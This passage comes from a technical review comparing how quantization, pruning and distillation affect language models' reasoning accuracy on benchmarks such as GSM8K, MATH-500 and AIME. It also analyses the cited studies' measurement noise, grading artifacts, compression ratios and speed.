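Von Rad and colleagues suggest that small rounding errors add up over longer solutions, although Qwen2.5-7B also had to write long solutions to the same problems and lost at most 3.4 points. Another possible cause is the required answer format, since grading software can miss correct answers outside the marked box. In an extreme case, using lm-evaluation-harness, Srivastava and colleagues got MATH scores of 0.2% for full-precision Llama-3.1-8B and 2.7% for Qwen2.5-32B, which solves 95% of GSM8K. The software must have missed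 nearly all the correct answers. Nothing so extreme happened in the UniComp tests, but if quantization made Llama less consistent about the format, some of the 10 lost points would be formatting errors.

### Smaller gaps for Qwen2.5-7B

Qwen2.5-7B tolerated pruning much better.

| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HellaSwag | ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.7 | 75.6 | 80.4 | 55.3 |
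| AWQ, 4-bit | 86.6 | 72.2 | 79.6 | 54.4 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 86.6 | 72.6 | 79.7 | 54.4 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 85.8 | 74.0 | 79.9 | 55.6 |
| Wanda, 50% | 75.8 | 42.6 | 73.7 | 45.3 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 74.9 | 43.2 | 75.4 | 49.1 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 41.9 | 6.8 | 67.2 | 44.6 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 39.4 | 9.2 | 63.0 | 44.7 |
| LRC-4B | 64.3 | 15.8 | 70.7 | 52.1 |

Pruning Qwen to 50% sparsity with Wanda lowered its GSM8K score by 11 points, compared with 57 for Llama. The same pruned Qwen model lost 33 points on MATH-500, so testing it only on GSM8K would understate the harm from removing half the weights. For Qwen, the gap between quantization and pruning is therefore small only on GSM8K, the easier test.

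Quantization scored highest for both models, but which of pruning and distillation came second differed between them. Minitron-Width beat all the pruned Llama models on GSM8K and MATH-500. Among the pruned Qwen models, LRC-4B beat only those with 2:4 sparsity. It scored lower on both tests than those whose zeros could be anywhere, by about 27 points on MATH-500. LRC-4B also started from a different teacher than the Minitron students and had much less training, so these results don't show which distillation method is better.

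The Qwen scores for AWQ and GPTQ probably contain an error. The two methods have identical scores, to two decimal places, on GSM8K, MMLU and ARC Challenge. Their scores on the other tests differ, which shows that they round the model's weights differently, so three exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. A copying mistake would explain them. Such an error would not change the comparison with pruning, because SmoothQuant's GSM8K score is also close to the original model's, and AWQ and GPTQ have different scores on MATH-500.

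Von Rad and colleagues also pruned and quantized other models, including the Qwen3 reasoning models, which have 0.6 to 32 billion weights. Larger models usually kept more of their accuracy. Pruning left the two smallest with only 6% to 25% of their GSM8K scores, and quantization reduced small models' scores by up to 30%. The usual ranking did not hold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Pruning worked comparatively well on them and quantization comparatively badly, which the researchers attribute to quantization methods being designed for ordinary models. They left distillation out of these extra tests because it would have taken too much computation.

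### Compression time, file size and speed

Von Rad and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of each method for Llama-3.1-8B on Nvidia H100 processors. The compression times for Minitron are estimates based on Nvidia's description of its training.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Time to compress | File size | Tokens per second | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 15.0 GB | 41,500 | 955 ms |
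| Wanda, 50% | 41 seconds | 15.0 GB | 42,300 | 938 ms |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 4 minutes | 15.0 GB | 42,400 | 949 ms |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 41 seconds | 15.0 GB | 71,200 | 588 ms |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 4 minutes | 15.0 GB | 72,500 | 590 ms |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 10 minutes | 5.4 GB | 41,600 | 730 ms |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 14 minutes | 8.5 GB | 55,100 | 717 ms |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 17 minutes | 5.4 GB | 38,200 | 661 ms |
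| Minitron-Width | about 120 hours | 8.5 GB | 68,600 | 664 ms |
| Minitron-Depth | about 140 hours | 8.5 GB | 78,600 | 548 ms |

Pruning is the fastest way to compress a model, but it brought little benefit here. With zeros at random positions, the model was no smaller and only 2% faster than the original. The 2:4 pattern made models more than 70% faster, but these models solved less than a tenth of the GSM8K problems, and their files were no smaller.

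The 4-bit models were almost two-thirds smaller than the original and had 24% to 31% lower latency, but they did not produce more tokens per second in total, and AWQ produced 8% fewer. This fits the earlier finding that W4A16 loses its speed advantage when a processor handles many requests at once. SmoothQuant, which does its arithmetic with 8-bit integers, produced 33% more tokens per second than the original.

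The memory measurement for the SmoothQuant model looks wrong. The model used 20.3 GB of graphics memory, almost as much as the original's 20.4 GB, although its file is 6.5 GB smaller. The 4-bit models used 10.5 GB, and their memory use fell by about as much as their file size.

Minitron-Depth was the fastest model, at 1.9 times the original's tokens per second, but it also took by far the most processor time to make. The estimate assumes 20,480 GB of graphics memory, or 256 processors with 80 GB each. At 120 hours, the width version would have taken about 31,000 processor-hours. This may be too high, because the 8.8 × 10²¹ operations estimated in the discussion of distillation would mean that each processor ran at about 8% of its peak speed, which is slow for training. Even a fifth of that time would be about 6,000 processor-hours, compared with ten minutes for GPTQ.

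### Unequal compression ratios

Comparing 4-bit quantization with 50% pruning means comparing models of different sizes. Going from 16 bits to 4 nominally shrinks a model fourfold, while removing half the weights can at most halve its size. The compression ratios measured from file sizes are lower, at 2.8 for the 4-bit models, 1.8 for SmoothQuant and both Minitron students, and 1.0 (no reduction) for all the pruned models.

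The 4-bit models scored higher than every pruned and distilled model on GSM8K and MATH-500, even though they took up the least space. The unequal compression ratios therefore favored pruning and distillation, and compressing the pruned models further to equalize the ratios would widen the gap.

The SmoothQuant model and the better Minitron student both take up 8.5 GB, but SmoothQuant scored 73.1% on GSM8K and the student scored 51.6%. SparseGPT, with half the model's weights pruned, scored 36.9%. That model would take up about 9.3 GB if stored as nonzero weights plus a mask of one bit per weight, assuming that the tables for input and output tokens (about 1 billion weights in all) stay unpruned at 16 bits.

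The same calculation gives the sparsity that pruning alone would need to match a 4-bit file. The 5.4 GB file leaves about 4.2 bits for each weight in the layers. With 16-bit weights and a one-bit mask, the share of zeros *s* has to satisfy

$$16(1-s) + 1 = 4.2,$$

so *s* is 0.8. Pruning would have to remove four-fifths of those weights. At 70% sparsity, Wanda had already pushed the perplexity of LLaMA-7B to about 30, even after an update of the remaining weights.

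On a busy server, the amount of arithmetic can matter more than file size, and the two measures rank the models differently. Von Rad and colleagues calculate 1.92 trillion operations for one pass through the original model or any quantized version, and a little over 1 trillion for either Minitron student. No quantized model generated as many tokens per second as the students, so SmoothQuant and Minitron are not direct substitutes for someone who needs that speed.

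A smaller model from the same family may be more useful in that case. In the tests by Srivastava and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B solved 84.7% of GSM8K, or 92% as much as the 91.8% that Qwen2.5-7B solved. LRC-4B, which has more weights than Qwen2.5-3B, kept 74% of its teacher's score in the UniComp tests. The two studies graded answers differently, but the gap between 92% and 74% is large. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, about a thousand times as many as Low-Rank Clone used. LRC-4B is therefore much cheaper to make, but a user who can download Qwen2.5-3B does not pay for its training.

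The methods also received unequal amounts of training. The Minitron students trained on tens of billions of tokens, while the pruned models in UniComp had no retraining. The pruned models were also at a disadvantage because their default calibration data came from general web text. With mathematics and science problems as calibration data, SparseGPT's GSM8K score for Llama rose from 36.9% to 55%, which is still 17 points below GPTQ. UniComp's results therefore describe quick pruning without retraining at one level of sparsity, and do not show how many weights a model can lose before its arithmetic accuracy falls.

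### The sparse Llama model in ThinkSLM

Srivastava and colleagues tested a pruned model that had received such a repair, Sparse-Llama-3.1-8B-2of4. Its developers pruned Llama-3.1-8B to the 2:4 pattern with SparseGPT and then trained it by distillation on 13 billion tokens. The pruned model solved 51.9% of GSM8K, compared with 83.5% for the dense (unpruned) model. It correctly sorted 47.3% of lists of eight positive numbers, compared with 86.0% for the dense model. Both models took up 15 GB on disk. The researchers conclude from results like these that pruning and distillation harm reasoning more than quantization does.

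But the dense model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the sparse one is probably a base model. Its name lacks the word "Instruct", and its responses read like continued web text. One prompt contained five worked examples, a sixth problem about the number of instructions in two recipes, and finally a question about whether the model could solve it. The response was "Let me know in the comments below!" The response to another problem was only that yes, it could solve the question. The response to a science question about a planet's rotation was computer code.

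Using an instruction-tuned model instead of a base model can by itself change a score by this much. In the same study, unpruned Llama-3.2-1B solved 33.4% of GSM8K in its instruction-tuned version and 6.4% in its base version. The scores for Qwen2.5-3B were closer, at 84.7% and 77.9%.

The gap between the sparse and dense Llama models also depends heavily on the prompt and the grading.

| Test | Dense, instruction-tuned | Sparse, 2:4 |
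|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, question alone | 83.5 | 51.9 |
| GSM8K, with "Let's think step by step" | 85.3 | 60.3 |
| GSM8K, with five worked examples | 83.5 | 9.7 |
| GSM8K, five examples, lm-evaluation-harness | 74.8 | 57.2 or 61.5 |
| CommonsenseQA, lm-evaluation-harness | 77.4 | 74.5 |
| HellaSwag, lm-evaluation-harness | 79.2 | 77.6 |

Adding five worked examples lowered the sparse model's score from 51.9% to 9.7% when the prompt ended by asking whether the model could solve the problem. The lm-evaluation-harness prompt also includes five examples but ends where the next answer should begin, so a base model only has to continue the pattern. The sparse model scored around 60% with that prompt, which shrinks the loss from 74 points to between 13 and 18. The loss is given as a range because the researchers seem to have swapped the rows for this model and a version fine-tuned on GSM8K, leaving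 two possible scores.

Srivastava and colleagues left the pruned models out of their main CommonsenseQA and ARC tests because the responses were nonsensical and accuracy was close to zero. Yet when lm-evaluation-harness compared the probabilities of the answers, the pruned model scored 74.5% on CommonsenseQA, only 3 points below the unpruned one. The pruned model usually gave the right option the highest probability but did not state it when asked.

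The same problem probably explains the sparse model's score of zero for finding mistakes in worked solutions. In part of that test, the model has to judge whether a solution is correct, and its judgments are scored as a correlation from −100 to 100, with 0 for random guesses. The sparse model got −100. A model with ordinary reasoning errors would score near 0 because it would sometimes be right by accident, so −100 more likely means that the grading program found no usable judgment in any response.

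Srivastava and colleagues also report that pruned models handle altered GSM8K problems poorly. The sparse Llama model lost 16.7 points on these problems, but the dense model lost nearly as many (16.4). The sparse model's relative loss was larger, 32% compared with 20%, because it started from a lower score.

### Pruned models with matching training

The study's comparison for its pruned Mistral model has a similar flaw. The pruned model scored 30.3% on GSM8K, compared with 54.8% for the official Mistral-7B version 0.3, but it was made from OpenHermes-2.5, a differently trained version of Mistral. The researchers also tested pruned versions of phi-2 and TinyLlama, without giving scores for the unpruned originals.

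Only the three Llama-2 models with 7 billion weights allow a clean comparison. All were fine-tuned on GSM8K, and they differ in sparsity.

| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on GSM8K | GSM8K, step-by-step prompt | GSM8K, lm-evaluation-harness | CommonsenseQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 34.3 | 37.3 | 41.4 | 75.3 |
| 50% sparsity | 36.4 | 36.5 | 32.2 | 71.0 |
| 70% sparsity | 36.3 | 34.2 | 30.4 | 68.5 |

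With the step-by-step prompt, the pruned models did slightly better than the unpruned one. In lm-evaluation-harness, the model with 70% sparsity scored 3.1 points lower than the unpruned one, which is within the 95% margin of 3.7. Pruning therefore caused no clear loss of arithmetic accuracy, but it did lower scores on CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag. In UniComp, by contrast, arithmetic suffered most.

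Fine-tuning on GSM8K is the likely reason. A Llama-2 model with 70% sparsity, retrained on 50 billion tokens of general text but not fine-tuned on GSM8K, scored only 4.6% with the step-by-step prompt. The fine-tuned models learned or relearned to solve GSM8K problems, but had no comparable training to restore their commonsense reasoning. The unpruned model scored only 34%, so the comparison may not hold for models that solve most of the test.

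The Llama-2 results also show why poor sorting is weak evidence against pruning. Neither the pruned versions nor the unpruned one correctly sorted any of the lists of 16 or 32 positive numbers, so pruning did not cause the failures. Llama-2 may never have been able to sort lists that long, or fine-tuning on word problems may have removed the ability.

One set of models in the study combines pruning with quantization. The sparse Llama-3.1 model, after fine-tuning on GSM8K, scored 62.0% with 16-bit weights and 60.6% with 4-bit weights, a difference well within chance. The 4-bit version takes up 4.5 GB. A dense 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B takes up 5.4 GB and scored 83.8% with the same prompt, 23 points higher, though this difference again includes the effect of instruction training.

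### No purely distilled models in ThinkSLM

This study gives even less support to the claim that distillation harms reasoning. Srivastava and colleagues list results for pruned and distilled models under one heading, but none of those models was only distilled. The sparse Llama model was pruned and then distilled to repair the damage, so its low score is not evidence that distillation harms reasoning. It might have scored much lower without that training, since the two 2:4 versions of Llama-3.1-8B that von Rad and colleagues made without retraining solved only 4% and 9% of GSM8K.

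The study also includes Minitron-4B, which Nvidia made by structured pruning and distillation, but groups it with the other small models. It solved 28% of GSM8K problems when given only the question and 35% when also given five examples. It is a base model too, and the researchers did not test the larger model it came from, so the results cannot show how much accuracy it lost. The tests do not include DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the best-known family of distilled reasoning models.

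The abstract of the final version of *ThinkSLM* says that pruning disrupts reasoning but no longer mentions distillation as a cause of damage. The direct comparison between distillation and quantization therefore rests on the three distilled models in UniComp, each made by cutting down a larger model.

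## Accuracy on competition mathematics and other hard problems

Reasoning models solve nearly all of GSM8K, so researchers test compressed versions on harder problems, mostly from AIME. On these problems, 8-bit quantization causes no measurable loss of accuracy, and 4-bit quantization causes at most a small loss, except in the smallest models. Quantizing to 3 bits or pruning half the weights usually reduces accuracy severely. Distillation does much better here than in UniComp because the students are complete models rather than cut-down copies of their teacher.

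### How much AIME scores vary by chance

A reasoning model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), single runs of the uncompressed R1-Distill-Llama-70B on 30 AIME problems scored from 30% to 70%. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across 20 runs of each of nine models. The 15-point figure may be a range rather than a standard deviation, which cannot exceed 9.1 points for 30 independent answers. Changing the hardware also changed AIME scores, by up to 6 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

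Averaging several runs reduces this noise. If single runs have a standard deviation of *σ*, the average of *k* runs has one of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

In *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured standard deviations of 2.8 to 7.7 points on AIME 2024 for versions of DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The table gives the 95% margin for the difference between two models, assuming a standard deviation of 5 points.

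| Test | Margin in points |
|---|---|
| One run on 30 problems | 14 |
| Average of three runs on 30 problems | 8 |
| Average of eight runs on 30 problems | 5 |
| One run on 120 problems | 7 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), averages over eight attempts per problem still had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, close to the 1.8 that the formula predicts.

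AIME scores also depend on which problems are used, so scores from different sets are not comparable. In *ReQAT* (2026), R1-Distill-Qwen-14B scored 68.3% on AIME 2024 at full precision, but Liu and colleagues measured 55.8% for the same model on AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

### Reasoning models at 8, 4 and 3 bits

Liu and colleagues tested the R1-Distill models, from 1.5 to 70 billion weights, and QwQ-32B. Alibaba trained QwQ-32B with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers instead of having it imitate a teacher's solutions. The researchers combined four years of AIME problems into a set of 120. Every score in the study's first version corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 120, which suggests that each model made one attempt per problem.

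The table gives AIME scores in percent. The W8A8 and W4A4 columns are for FlatQuant, which learns a transformation for each layer to spread out outliers. In both columns, the key-value cache uses the same number of bits per value as the weights.

| Model | 16-bit | W8A8 | 4-bit AWQ | 4-bit GPTQ | 3-bit AWQ | 3-bit GPTQ | W4A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.0 | 50.8 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 35.8 | 25.0 |
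| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 34.2 | 35.0 | 28.3 | 34.2 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 55.8 | 55.8 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 47.5 | 52.5 | 47.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61.7 | 62.5 | 61.7 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 73.3 | 72.5 | 69.2 | 73.3 | 58.3 | 72.5 | 71.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 59.2 | 59.2 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 42.5 | 40.0 | 50.8 |

At 8 bits, no model in the table lost more than one problem out of 120. The choice of quantization method still matters for very small models. SmoothQuant lowered R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's average score on five tests by 4.4 points, while FlatQuant lowered it by 0.4 and QuaRot raised it by 1.0.

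At 4 bits, the models in the table lost an average of 3.6 points with AWQ and 2.6 with GPTQ. All but two of the individual changes are within the 7-point margin. The exceptions are both with GPTQ, where R1-Distill-Llama-70B lost 11.7 points and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost 8.3.

With 4-bit weights, four of the seven models lost between 1.4 and 2.6 points on average over five tests, even with the better of AWQ and GPTQ for each model. The other three lost no more than 1 point, the limit Liu and colleagues set for "lossless". Choosing the better of two noisy scores also makes quantization look slightly better than it is. Liu and colleagues call 4-bit weights nearly lossless, but "a small loss" describes these results more accurately than "lossless". The abstract of their final version, which adds Qwen3-8B, still describes both W8A8 and W4A16 as lossless.

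The losses at 3 bits are much larger. With AWQ, every model in the table lost at least 8 points, and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B fell from 21.7% to 3.3%. GPTQ did better than AWQ on the Qwen-based models, possibly because Liu and colleagues calibrated GPTQ on solutions by reasoning models but calibrated AWQ on general text.

Rounding activations as well as weights to 4 bits can greatly reduce accuracy with simpler methods. QwQ-32B scored 32.5% with MXFP4 and 71.7% with FlatQuant, while R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored 6.7% and 50.8%, respectively.

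Some failures depend on a detail of one model family. Quantizing only the key-value cache to 4 bits with QuaRot reduced R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to 0% on AIME and 0.7% on GSM8K. Liu and colleagues trace this to huge outliers in the constants the model adds when computing the cache. With a method that rounds the cache before adding those constants, the model scored 40.8% on AIME.

### Larger losses on harder problems

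Liu and colleagues report that quantization lowers scores by up to four times as many points on AIME as on GSM8K. In their results for 3-bit AWQ, the ratio is larger still for most models. The table gives the points lost.

| Model | AIME | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 18.3 | 35.6 | 18.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 15.0 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 19.2 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
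| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 8.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 15.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 16.7 | 4.0 | 0.6 |

On GSM8K and MATH-500 alone, the 3-bit QwQ-32B looks as good as the original. The smallest model is an exception because its original AIME score was only 21.7, which left it few points to lose. It lost 85% of its AIME score and 22% of its GSM8K score.

Part of this pattern comes from the accuracy scale. A model that solves over 90% of a test probably solves many of the problems with ease, so slight damage rarely changes the result. Comparing the percentage increase in wrong answers partly corrects for this. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, wrong answers rose by about 27% on both AIME and GSM8K, so the damage was similar by this measure. For R1-Distill-Llama-70B, they rose by 41% on AIME, the harder test, and only 10% on GSM8K.

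The same trend appears within MATH-500. With FlatQuant at W4A4, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B stayed close to its full-precision accuracy overall but lost more than 2 points on the hardest level. Quantization also lowered scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming contest problems, where R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B each lost between 8 and 10 points with 3-bit AWQ.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model more sensitive to quantization than distillation does. With 3-bit AWQ, QwQ-32B lost 15 points on AIME and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost 10. But the distilled model lost more with 3-bit GPTQ (4.2 points, compared with 0.8 for QwQ) and with W4A4 FlatQuant. The margin of error for comparing two losses on 120 problems is about 10 points, so none of these gaps is clear evidence. Even a clear gap between these two models would not settle the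 question, because they also differ in their training data.

### Newer reasoning models

*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found the same effects of size and difficulty in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. At 4 bits, Qwen3-30B lost less than 4 points on most reasoning tests, but Qwen3-4B lost a large part of its score on AIME 2025. The losses were larger at 3 bits, and scores fell more on reasoning tests than on general tests.

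*Right On Q* (2026) gives results for an even smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on three years of AIME problems. AutoRound is a newer post-training method that tunes whether each weight rounds up or down.

| Qwen3-1.7B | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 90.6 | 90.1 | 41.9 |
| 3-bit AutoRound | 83.8 | 75.2 | 14.4 |
| 3-bit GPTQ | 53.7 | 20.1 | 0.4 |
| 2-bit AutoRound | 11.3 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
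| 2-bit GPTQ | 1.9 | 2.5 | 0.0 |

The 3-bit AutoRound model kept 93% of its GSM8K score but only about a third of its AIME score. With 3-bit GPTQ, the AIME score corresponds to one correct answer in 270 attempts. The choice of quantization method matters much more at 3 bits in this smaller model than at 4 bits in larger models.

The choice of quantization method also matters when activations are quantized. In *CodeQuant2* (2026), Qwen3-8B with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations scored 52.1% on AIME 2025 using an older method and 61.3% using its successor.

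Developers can use fewer than 2 bits per weight if they train the model for it. *ThinkBit* (2026) tested Bonsai, a family of such models from PrismML. A version with about 8 billion weights, at 1.13 bits each, takes up 1.16 GB. It solved 77.8% of GSM8K and 71.8% of MATH-500, but only 12.6% of AIME.

### Quantization and pruning on the same reasoning models

Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, compared quantized and pruned versions of the R1-Distill models. They used the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and two easier tests:

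- FOLIO has 203 logic questions. The model reads several statements and decides whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain, so guessing scores about 33%.
- Temporal Sequences has 250 questions with four options. Each gives a timeline of someone's day and asks when that person could have done something else.

Each model's scores in the next table are averages of three runs. AlphaPruning uses SparseGPT but removes more weights from some layers than others. GPTAQ is a newer variant of GPTQ.

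| Model | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | Temporal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B, 16-bit | 65.6 | 79.8 | 99.9 | 81.8 |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 66.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 | 81.2 |
| 4-bit AWQ | 63.4 | 78.5 | 99.3 | 80.4 |
| 3-bit GPTAQ | 54.4 | 77.3 | 99.7 | 77.1 |
| 3-bit GPTQ | 46.7 | 71.8 | 99.3 | 72.6 |
| 50% AlphaPruning | 26.7 | 74.2 | 97.7 | 66.2 |
| 50% SparseGPT | 23.3 | 71.6 | 97.6 | 64.2 |
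| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, 16-bit | 64.4 | 82.3 | 99.9 | 82.2 |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 68.9 | 80.6 | 99.6 | 83.0 |
| 3-bit GPTQ | 44.4 | 74.2 | 98.9 | 72.5 |
| 50% SparseGPT | 25.6 | 75.1 | 97.9 | 66.2 |

Quantization again reduced accuracy less than pruning did, even at 3 bits, where the quantized models take up much less space than the pruned ones. The averages understate the difference, because scores on Temporal Sequences barely change. On AIME, the 70-billion-parameter model lost 19 points with 3-bit GPTQ and 42 with SparseGPT.

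The advantage of 3-bit quantization over pruning disappeared in a smaller model. R1-Distill-Llama-8B averaged 65.2% at full precision, 47.8% with 3-bit GPTQ and 49.3% with 50% AlphaPruning. It averaged 64.1% at 30% sparsity, but pruning at that level saves little memory. Storing the remaining weights at 16 bits with a one-bit mask takes 0.7 × 16 + 1 = 12.2 bits per weight, about three times as much as 4-bit quantization.

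Zhang and colleagues tested 15 combinations of four distilled models and four 4-bit methods on AIME. Seven scored higher than the original model, six scored lower and two were practically the same. Scores rose by 0.4 points on average, and none of the 15 changes exceeded the 8-point margin. Chance would produce results like these if 4-bit rounding had no effect on AIME scores, so the higher scores are no reason to think that quantization improves reasoning.

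The 4-bit models' results differed on the other tests. On Temporal Sequences, R1-Distill-Llama-8B fell from 81.5% to 65.9% with 4-bit GPTQ, although its AIME score did not change. With AWQ, its Temporal Sequences score rose to 84.0%. A loss this large on an easy test is unusual, and it seems to come from GPTQ rather than from 4-bit precision itself.

### Sparsity at which accuracy collapses

Zhang and colleagues also pruned two of the models in steps with SparseGPT. These scores come from single runs.

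| Sparsity | Llama-70B, AIME | Llama-70B, FOLIO | Llama-70B, Temporal | Qwen-32B, AIME | Qwen-32B, FOLIO | Qwen-32B, Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 78.8 | 100.0 | 66.7 | 82.3 | 100.0 |
| 10% | 60.0 | 81.3 | 99.6 | 70.0 | 81.3 | 100.0 |
| 30% | 63.3 | 79.3 | 99.6 | 56.7 | 81.3 | 100.0 |
| 40% | 56.7 | 73.9 | 98.8 | 53.3 | 78.3 | 100.0 |
| 50% | 26.7 | 70.9 | 97.2 | 30.0 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
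| 60% | 0.0 | 65.0 | 95.6 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 87.2 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 49.8 | 15.6 | 0.0 | 32.5 | 19.6 |
| 80% | 0.0 | 11.8 | 12.4 | 0.0 | 8.7 | 2.0 |

Models can lose fewer weights on harder tests before their accuracy collapses. On AIME, both models lost roughly half of their remaining score between 40% and 50% sparsity and solved no problems at 60%. The drops between 40% and 50% were 30 and 23 points, well above the 14-point margin for single runs. On Temporal Sequences, both models still scored 87% to 96% at 60% sparsity and collapsed only at 70%.

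FOLIO scores decline more gradually, partly because a model that always answers can score about 33% by guessing. Qwen-32B had fallen to that level at 70% sparsity. At 80%, both models scored far below chance because they often repeated themselves without ever answering.

How much sparsity a model can tolerate therefore depends on the task. Pruning 50% of a model's weights can remove more than half of its ability to solve AIME problems while barely lowering its score on a test like Temporal Sequences.

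### DeepSeek-R1 at 2 to 4 bits

DeepSeek released R1's 671 billion weights in an 8-bit floating-point format, so "full precision" for this model means 8 bits per weight, or about 671 GB. The company Unsloth published much smaller versions made by dynamic quantization, which gives different parts of the model different numbers of bits.

Zhang and colleagues ran each version of R1 once. The 2.51-bit version averaged 84.8% on their three tests, compared with 83.1% for the original. It answered five more questions correctly: one on AIME, three on FOLIO and one on Temporal Sequences. Because the average gives each test the same weight, the AIME question accounts for 1.1 points of the 1.7-point lead.

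Zhao and colleagues, at China Unicom, provide stronger evidence because they had each version answer every AIME problem eight times. They list the actual average number of bits per weight, and their 2-bit file appears to be the one Zhang and colleagues call 2.51-bit.

| DeepSeek-R1 | Average bits per weight | AIME 2024 | Standard deviation | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, through DeepSeek's service | 8 | 77.5 | 3.0 | 95.5 | 69.6 |
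| 4-bit | 4.82 | 75.4 | 3.1 | 95.6 | 70.0 |
| 3-bit, standard | 3.81 | 72.5 | 6.1 | 94.2 | 65.8 |
| 3-bit, dynamic | 3.59 | 75.4 | 4.7 | 95.4 | 69.0 |
| 2-bit, dynamic | 2.70 | 75.8 | 5.8 | 95.3 | 68.9 |

The dynamic 2-bit version scored 1.7 points below the original on AIME, well within the margin of error for eight runs. It also scored higher than the standard 3-bit version on all three tests, despite being smaller.

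The placement of the bits probably explains this. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its weights are in experts, and it uses only a few experts for each token. The dynamic version stores almost all expert weights at 2 bits but keeps the attention matrices and other parts that every token passes through at 4 to 6 bits. The standard 2-bit format uses 2 bits for several of those shared parts too. When Zhao and colleagues applied the standard format to DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model with the same architecture, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 38.3% to 15.4%. That version averages 2.91 bits per weight, so it is larger than the dynamic version of R1 that worked well.

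Methods that share a label such as "3-bit" can also differ. Zhao and colleagues found no loss on AIME 2024 when they quantized R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to the standard 3-bit format (71.2%, compared with 69.6% at full precision). Zhang and colleagues measured a 20-point loss for the same model with 3-bit GPTQ. The standard format stores some matrices at 4 to 6 bits and averages 3.81 bits across R1, while 3-bit GPTQ with groups of 128 weights uses about 3.15 bits throughout the layers. The warning that 3 bits are risky therefore applies mainly to methods that round every layer to 3 bits.

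### Distilled students and the quantized teacher

R1 and the models distilled from it let us compare quantizing a large model with distilling it into smaller ones. The sizes in the table are the number of weights multiplied by the nominal bits per weight, and the scores are from Zhang and colleagues.

| Model | Size | AIME 2024 | Average of three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 8-bit original | 671 GB | 73.3 | 83.1 |
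| DeepSeek-R1, 2.51-bit | 211 GB | 76.7 | 84.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.73-bit | 145 GB | 66.7 | 81.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.58-bit | 133 GB | 66.7 | 78.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B, 16-bit | 140 GB | 65.6 | 81.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B, 4-bit GPTQ | 35 GB | 66.7 | 81.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, 16-bit | 64 GB | 64.4 | 82.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, 4-bit GPTQ | 16 GB | 68.9 | 83.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 16-bit | 16 GB | 42.2 | 65.2 |
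| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 16-bit | 14 GB | 46.7 | 66.8 |

The 2.51-bit R1 averaged 3 points more than the distilled model with 70 billion 16-bit weights. But it is 1.5 times as large, or 1.6 times (about 226 GB) if its size is calculated from its actual average of 2.70 bits per weight. Its whole lead comes from AIME, where the 11-point difference is about as large as the margin of error for these runs. The 1.73-bit R1 is nearly the same size as the distilled model and performed about as well.

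The eight-run scores from Zhao and colleagues show a clearer advantage for the quantized teacher, though against a smaller student. The 2-bit R1 scored 75.8% on AIME and 68.9% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 69.6% and 61.9% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B at full precision. But even at 16 bits, the student takes up less than a third as much space as the 2-bit R1, and a 4-bit version of the student lost no accuracy on either test. A single 24 GB graphics card can run that 4-bit version, provided the chain of thought does not fill the remaining memory, but cannot run any version of R1.

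Distillation did much worse in UniComp, where Minitron-Width scored only two-thirds as high as its teacher on GSM8K. Pruning had removed almost half of the Minitron students' weights before distillation, while DeepSeek started with unpruned models.

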